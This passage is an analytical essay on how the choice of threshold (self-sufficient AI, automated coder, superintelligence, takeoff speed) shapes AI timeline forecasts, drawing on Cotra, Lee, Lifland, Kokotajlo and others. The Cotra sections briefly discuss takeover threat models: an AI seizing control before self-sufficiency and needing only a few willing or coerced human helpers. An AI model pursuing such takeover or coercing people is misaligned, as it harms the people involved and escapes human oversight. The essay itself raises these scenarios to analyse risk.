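More research doesn't necessarily help people make decisions faster either. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the last century of progress happening ten times as fast, with the Cuban Missile Crisis lasting 31 hours. If only technology sped up, it would be as if history had kept its usual pace but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. As an example of rigid institutions, they note that American regulators held a key meeting on a COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the law required at least 15 days' public notice.

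Economic time would therefore greatly overstate how long governments have to respond. In the four-year example, researchers might do decades' worth of work, but an American president would serve only one term. AI advisers could help people understand events faster, though MacAskill and Moorhouse still expect human brains and institutional schedules to limit good decisions. Separate estimates for each kind of work, such as safety research or treaty negotiations, would be more useful than a single figure for "effective time".

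### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes a threshold based on independence from humans. AI is self-sufficient if existing AI systems, with their machines and infrastructure, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. This resembles her "adequacy" test for AI research but covers everything AI needs to exist.

Robots would first have to maintain power stations and data centres, replacing parts as they wore out. To grow, the AIs could start by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same chips. Eventually they would need more hardware, which would mean mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching chips and constructing buildings to house them. In the long run they would also have to find new materials and energy sources, cope with their own industrial pollution, and protect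 themselves against disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

AI could have all the necessary abilities without being self-sufficient, if people still did the physical work at power stations. Cotra considers it an advantage that the definition depends on deployment. In Planned Obsolescence, she writes that she expects AI companies, chip makers and their suppliers to race to automate their own operations as soon as they can. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay widespread use within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. Anyone who expects a longer delay disagrees with her about the future, and a definition based only on ability would hide that disagreement.

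Cotra also chose this threshold because it is connected to human extinction. An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would destroy itself as well. But an AI could take over the world before then and make people work for it, so she warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before taking precautions. She expects a period in which people still do some tasks and nobody knows whether the machines could manage without them.

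AI clearly isn't self-sufficient in 2026. In January, Cotra thought it might become so within five years and more likely than not would within ten. She wrote that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI could probably continue to live and grow for centuries. She suspected that many people who say we already have AGI would find this crazy, which was one reason she preferred self-sufficiency as a more concrete milestone.

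### Bodies that last

Cotra and Lee debate this forecast in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robotics and self-driving cars, gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

He bases this partly on watching robots spread more slowly than he expected. Six years earlier, he had seen Starship's delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels, bringing people lunch at an American university. They worked well, and he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Waymo's self-driving cars also work, but they need years of factory building and regulatory approval before they could replace most taxi drivers.

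Humanoid robots have further to go. Lee says their hands lack the touch and fine control of human hands, so they struggle to pick things up without crushing them. A prototype might also need repairs after a few days, while a person can work for decades. Even after somebody builds a good prototype, Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to produce the 100 million or billion cheap, repairable robots that could replace people.

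Cotra replies that the main problem may be the robots' AI. Manufacturers already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year, and better AI could make their existing bodies much more useful. She thinks that if their bodies were good enough and production kept doubling every year, forecasters should extrapolate the trend, as they do for solar panels.

That extrapolation depends heavily on how many robots are needed. If manufacturers started at 10,000 a year and doubled production annually, they would have made a million robots after about 6.7 years and 100 million after 13.3. To reach 100 million within ten years, production would have to grow about 2.6-fold each year. These figures assume that robots never wear out. If each one lasted only a week before a major repair, keeping a million working would require 52 million repairs or replacements a year. Lee's point about durability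 is therefore more serious than his point about hands, since he agrees that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines to suit them.

Cotra also considers a route without humanoid robots, in which a superintelligence in a data centre might direct people and robots to develop tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves. Lee thinks a sufficiently clever AI would probably find something that works eventually, but that it could take decades. He compares the problem to building an artificial bird, which engineers still can't make as efficient as a real one, although they can build aeroplanes. If this route came first, self-sufficiency would follow superintelligence, so it could not be an early sign of it.

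### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee's other main objection concerns tacit knowledge, the knowledge that workers haven't written down. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings prevent a fault in a particular machine. AI could face the same problem throughout the economy.

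Cotra has two answers. Companies could train AI to do these jobs before anyone disappears, because automating them would be profitable. AI might also learn well enough to work out what it didn't know by reading textbooks, experimenting and doing the job badly at first.

Lee doubts that replacing the workers would make an existing chip factory much more productive. Cotra replies that the profit would come from building more factories, since demand for AI chips is already straining TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but suspects they are hard to build elsewhere because of tacit knowledge.

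His thought experiment is strongest against an AI that suddenly has to take over an industry it has never worked in. It is weaker against Cotra's forecast, because she assumes that AI and robots will gradually take over the work while experienced people are still there to teach them. But somebody still has to automate every essential step, including obscure ones that earn little money. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle those, so her answer to this objection depends on her answer to the previous one.

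Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of many jobs with specialised machines and hire people for the rest. That would be very profitable without making AI self-sufficient. He would change his mind if reliable humanoid robots spread quickly. Cotra would become more doubtful if automation stopped advancing through the chip and power industries.

They also discuss a weaker milestone, in which people wearing cameras and earpieces follow an AI's instructions to do the remaining physical tasks. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but would take tens of millions of people, because someone has to be at each mine and telephone pole. Cotra thinks thousands might eventually be enough if millions of robots did everything else. She guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people, and would like researchers to estimate the number properly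 and track it over time. Once that number fell to a few thousand, an AI trying to take over might need only a small group of willing or coerced helpers.

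## How much does the choice of threshold change a forecast?

Cotra thinks AI will probably be self-sufficient within ten years, while Lee's median is fifty years. Both mean the same thing by "self-sufficient", so they disagree about when it will happen. Other forecasts look as far apart only because they are for different events. To tell these cases apart, we can compare how much one person's forecasts vary across thresholds with how much different people's forecasts vary for the same threshold.

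### From 2047 to 2116

The largest known gap comes from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers. The AI Futures Project reports that the survey's median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for machines that could do every occupation. Counted from 2023, the second wait is almost four times as long as the first, at 93 years versus 24.

A job is a bundle of tasks, so the meanings of the two definitions don't easily explain a 69-year gap. Perhaps "tasks" made researchers think of short, self-contained problems, while "occupations" made them think of nurses and plumbers. If so, most of the gap comes from wording, though we can't tell exactly how much from the dates alone.

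The survey's results also depended on the form of the question. Some questions asked how likely a milestone was by a given year, and others asked for the year by which it would reach a given probability. Someone without a settled view might answer "2047" when asked for the year with a 50% chance, but "30%" when asked for the chance by 2047. The AI Futures Project describes the effect on the results as huge, and suspects that most experts haven't thought much about forecasting AGI.

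Quoting only one of the dates, 2047 or 2116, can make experts seem much bolder or much more cautious. In the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, someone cites 2116 alone as evidence that experts are far more conservative than the heads of AI companies. Both figures are old by the standards of the field. By December 2025, a combined estimate from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2030.

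### One forecaster, several thresholds

Wording matters less when a forecaster has thought carefully about each milestone, but the choice of threshold can still change the forecast a lot. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that if you expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily "double or triple" your median forecast.

In 2026, for example, she expected AI research to reach adequacy, the point at which AIs could make some progress without people, within a couple of years. She thought parity, when losing the AIs would slow research more than losing the people, might take another couple of years. Supremacy, when people only get in the way, would follow within one more year. Someone could reasonably call any of these milestones "automated AI research", so her forecast for it could be roughly two, four or five years.

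Lifland's forecasts are less spread out. In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP, an interview about *AI 2027* that he seems to have recorded early in 2026, he gives medians of about 2032 for an automated coder, 2035 for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything (TED-AI), and 2036 for superintelligence. From early 2026, the wait for superintelligence is about two-thirds longer than the wait for an automated coder.

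Mixing up thresholds can also exaggerate how much a forecaster has changed his mind. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when the scenario *AI 2027* came out, and according to Lifland it had since moved to 2030, a delay of two years. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) said in its headline that Kokotajlo had changed his mind, and reported a new date of 2034 for superintelligence, which looks like a delay of seven years when compared with the date in the scenario's title. The 2034 figure may not have been Kokotajlo's. Lifland says journalists attributed his results to Kokotajlo because the project's website at first displayed the model with Lifland's assumptions.

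### When a higher bar hardly matters

A harder threshold doesn't always bring a much later date. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe a simple method for dating an automated coder. It uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. If uplift is 2, they work twice as fast as they would without AI. The method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a constant rate, so

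Months to wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

In August 2026 Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 and its doubling time at five months, and thought that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The wait is then 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months. Changing his assumptions one at a time gives:

| Uplift needed | Doubling time | Wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
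| 20 | 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 32 | 5 months | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 20 | 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |

The figure of 32 comes from the group's full model, and the faster doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff. Raising the required uplift by more than half adds less than four months. The required uplift would have to rise to about 360 to double the wait.

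These are different guesses about what the same milestone requires, but the same arithmetic would apply to a stricter definition. If ability grows exponentially, a slightly higher threshold adds only a little time. Cotra's doubling or tripling is more likely when the new definition requires a much larger advance or adds an ability that improves at a different rate. For example, an automated coder doesn't need the best researcher's taste or robots that can repair a power station.

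Changing the test can also move a forecast without changing the milestone. Kokotajlo (2026) partly relies on METR's "time horizon", the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. In April he reduced the horizon he expected an automated coder to need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also thought the horizon was doubling every four months, so this change alone would bring his forecast date forward by about six months.

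Assumptions about how the time horizon grows can change a forecast much more than the choice of threshold does. In December 2025, Kokotajlo assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the last. When he switched to a constant doubling time and kept his other assumptions, his forecast for the automated coder moved back five years, to 2034.

### One threshold, several forecasters

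Forecasters can agree on a definition and still disagree a lot. Lifland and his two colleagues published these dates for an automated coder in August 2026, assuming that developers go as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
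| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Measured from August, Kokotajlo's median wait is 15 months and Lifland's is 41, almost three times as long. That difference is as large as the effect Cotra attributes to definitions, even though Kokotajlo and Lifland are colleagues who built a model together. Their 90% dates are 40 years apart, and a more exact definition would not narrow either gap.

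Which of two forecasters has the shorter timeline can depend on the milestone. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* expected an automated coder sooner than Lifland did, but expected TED-AI later.

New evidence has recently moved these forecasts more than most changes of definition would. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and by August it had moved to November 2027. METR then reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, which was the most aggressive, the chance of a speedup that large by November had been less than 4%.

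All six forecasters, including Lifland, now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Lifland's median for an automated coder was January 2030. A superhuman AI researcher must also be an automated coder, so his August median for the researcher can't have been earlier than that. His timeline therefore shortened by at least two years in under three months, even though the threshold stayed the same.

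The date still depends on the method. The update includes several for a superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in extra uplift per point of a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | late 2027 |
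| Extending AI company staff's own estimates of their uplift | mid-2028 |

Measured from November 2026, the waits range from three months to about a year and a half. The February date gets later when the model also has to match an estimate for May. The forecasters say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions.

The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. This is a real disagreement about the same milestone. But he also writes of a substantial chance of "superintelligence" in 2027, by which he means AI that can fully automate AI research or do all digital tasks. The AI Futures Project would call the first a superhuman AI researcher and the second a TED-AI, and reserves "superintelligence" for AI far better than the best humans. Its forecasters give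 a 35% to 65% chance of a TED-AI before 2028, which thezvi could describe as a chance of superintelligence.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam rejects the evidence behind such forecasts. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks imply. The length of task that AI could handle with 80% reliability at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. If he is right, automated coders and everything that depends on them will probably arrive later, whichever definition people choose.

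News coverage can put forecasts of different events side by side. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo on an intelligence explosion in 2027, and Cotra on evidence that "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. It also quotes Christiano's view that there is a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of someone overthrowing the government. The disaster Christiano fears wouldn't require extreme superintelligence. The article adds that most people who worry about such risks think the extreme ones are more likely a few years away than a few months.

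### From automated coder to superintelligence

The length of a takeoff is harder to forecast than its start. The AI Futures Project measures it from an automated coder to superintelligence. In December 2025 Lifland started from the model's results with his own assumptions, then adjusted them for things the model leaves out:

| Time from automated coder to superintelligence | Model | Lifland's view |
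|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| 1 to 3 years | 17% | 30% |
| Longer, or never | 57% | 40% |

Lifland raised the figure in the middle row the most. The model leaves out AI automation of chip design and production, and of the wider economy. He thought these could bring superintelligence within three years even if better research taste alone couldn't sustain an explosion. He also expected companies with vast amounts of AI labour to switch to research that needs less computing power. These adjustments are reasonable, but they rest on judgement. Kokotajlo wrote that he trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on dates, and that he didn't expect much evidence about takeoff speed within the next year.

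On AXRP, Lifland gives a median of two years for this takeoff and an 80th percentile of ten or a bit more. You can't get his median by subtracting his dates, since 2032 and 2036 are four years apart. Similarly, his medians for an automated coder and TED-AI are three years apart, but his median for the time between them is only about 1.25 years. Five equally likely futures, with invented dates, show how this can happen:

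| Future | Automated coder | TED-AI | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 2029 | 1 |
| B | 2029 | 2030 | 1 |
| C | 2031 | 2041 | 10 |
| D | 2033 | 2034 | 1 |
| E | 2045 | 2060 | 15 |

The median dates are 2031 and 2034, three years apart. But the takeoff lasts one year in three of the five futures, so its median length is one year. The slow takeoff in future C makes the median date for TED-AI later but doesn't change the median length. Subtracting published medians can therefore make a takeoff seem much slower than the forecaster expects.

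Later updates include evidence for both slower and faster takeoffs. In August the forecasters changed the model so that a company must train a new AI before it can benefit from better software, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. In November they cited a simple model by Tom Davidson that predicts superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion.

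A cruder method is to stretch the original scenario's timeline to match the observed pace of progress. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence in about a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that pace, the takeoff would last about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised the figure to about 75%, which shortens the takeoff to 16 months. But they expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly, which would lengthen it again unless AI made up the difference.

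### One history, several verdicts

Suppose we knew exactly what was going to happen. People could still disagree about whether the takeoff was fast. In the following invented history, AI is good at most things early on, but for a long time its copies can't work together in very large organisations:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2028 | A company builds an automated coder. |
| 1 January 2029 | AI's average ability across all intellectual skills equals a representative adult's. |
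| 1 April 2030 | The company builds a superhuman AI researcher. |
| 1 October 2030 | An AI meets the AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence. |
| 1 January 2031 | AI catches up with a representative adult at its last weak skill, working in a very large organisation. |
| 6 January 2031 | A billion copies, now able to cooperate, are vastly more capable than all of humanity was in 2014. |
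| 31 December 2031 | World output is just over twice what it was four years earlier. |
| 31 December 2033 | World output has doubled in a single year for the first time. |

Output grows by 5% in 2028, then by 15%, 25%, 40%, 60% and finally 100%. The verdicts are:

| Definition | Period | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, if AI must match people at every skill | 1 to 6 January 2031 (5 days) | fast |
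| Bostrom, if matching people on average is enough | January 2029 to January 2031 (2 years) | moderate |
| AI Futures Project, from automated coder | July 2028 to October 2030 (2¼ years) | not fast |
| The same, but from superhuman AI researcher | April to October 2030 (6 months) | fast |
| Christiano | a four-year doubling ends before the one-year doubling begins | slow |

The AI Futures Project's rows use Lifland's standard, which counts a takeoff as fast if it takes less than a year. That time is normally measured from the automated coder, and measuring it from the superhuman AI researcher instead would reverse the classification.

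Bostrom's definition alone can give two different answers, because he didn't specify how to decide when a machine with uneven abilities "roughly matches" a person. On the stricter reading, his takeoff begins three months after the AI Futures Project's takeoff ends. People who had prepared for a takeoff that starts at human level would then have five days to act, although AI would already have been doing all of a company's coding for two and a half years.

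Whether a takeoff is slow or fast by Christiano's definition depends on economic growth, so the answer can change even if AI gains each ability on the same date. Suppose that strikes and safety rules hold growth to 5% a year from 2028 until the end of 2032. Governments then lift the rules, and output doubles in 2033. Output grew by only 22% over the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as fast, though it would have been slow without the restrictions.

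The three definitions agree more easily in extreme cases. If AI went from automated coding to strong superintelligence in a week, passing human level on the way, and economic output then doubled within a year after decades of 3% growth, the takeoff would be fast under all of them. But Lifland's median of two years falls where the labels conflict, so his forecast is much clearer as a number of years between two named milestones than as a "fast" or "slow" takeoff.
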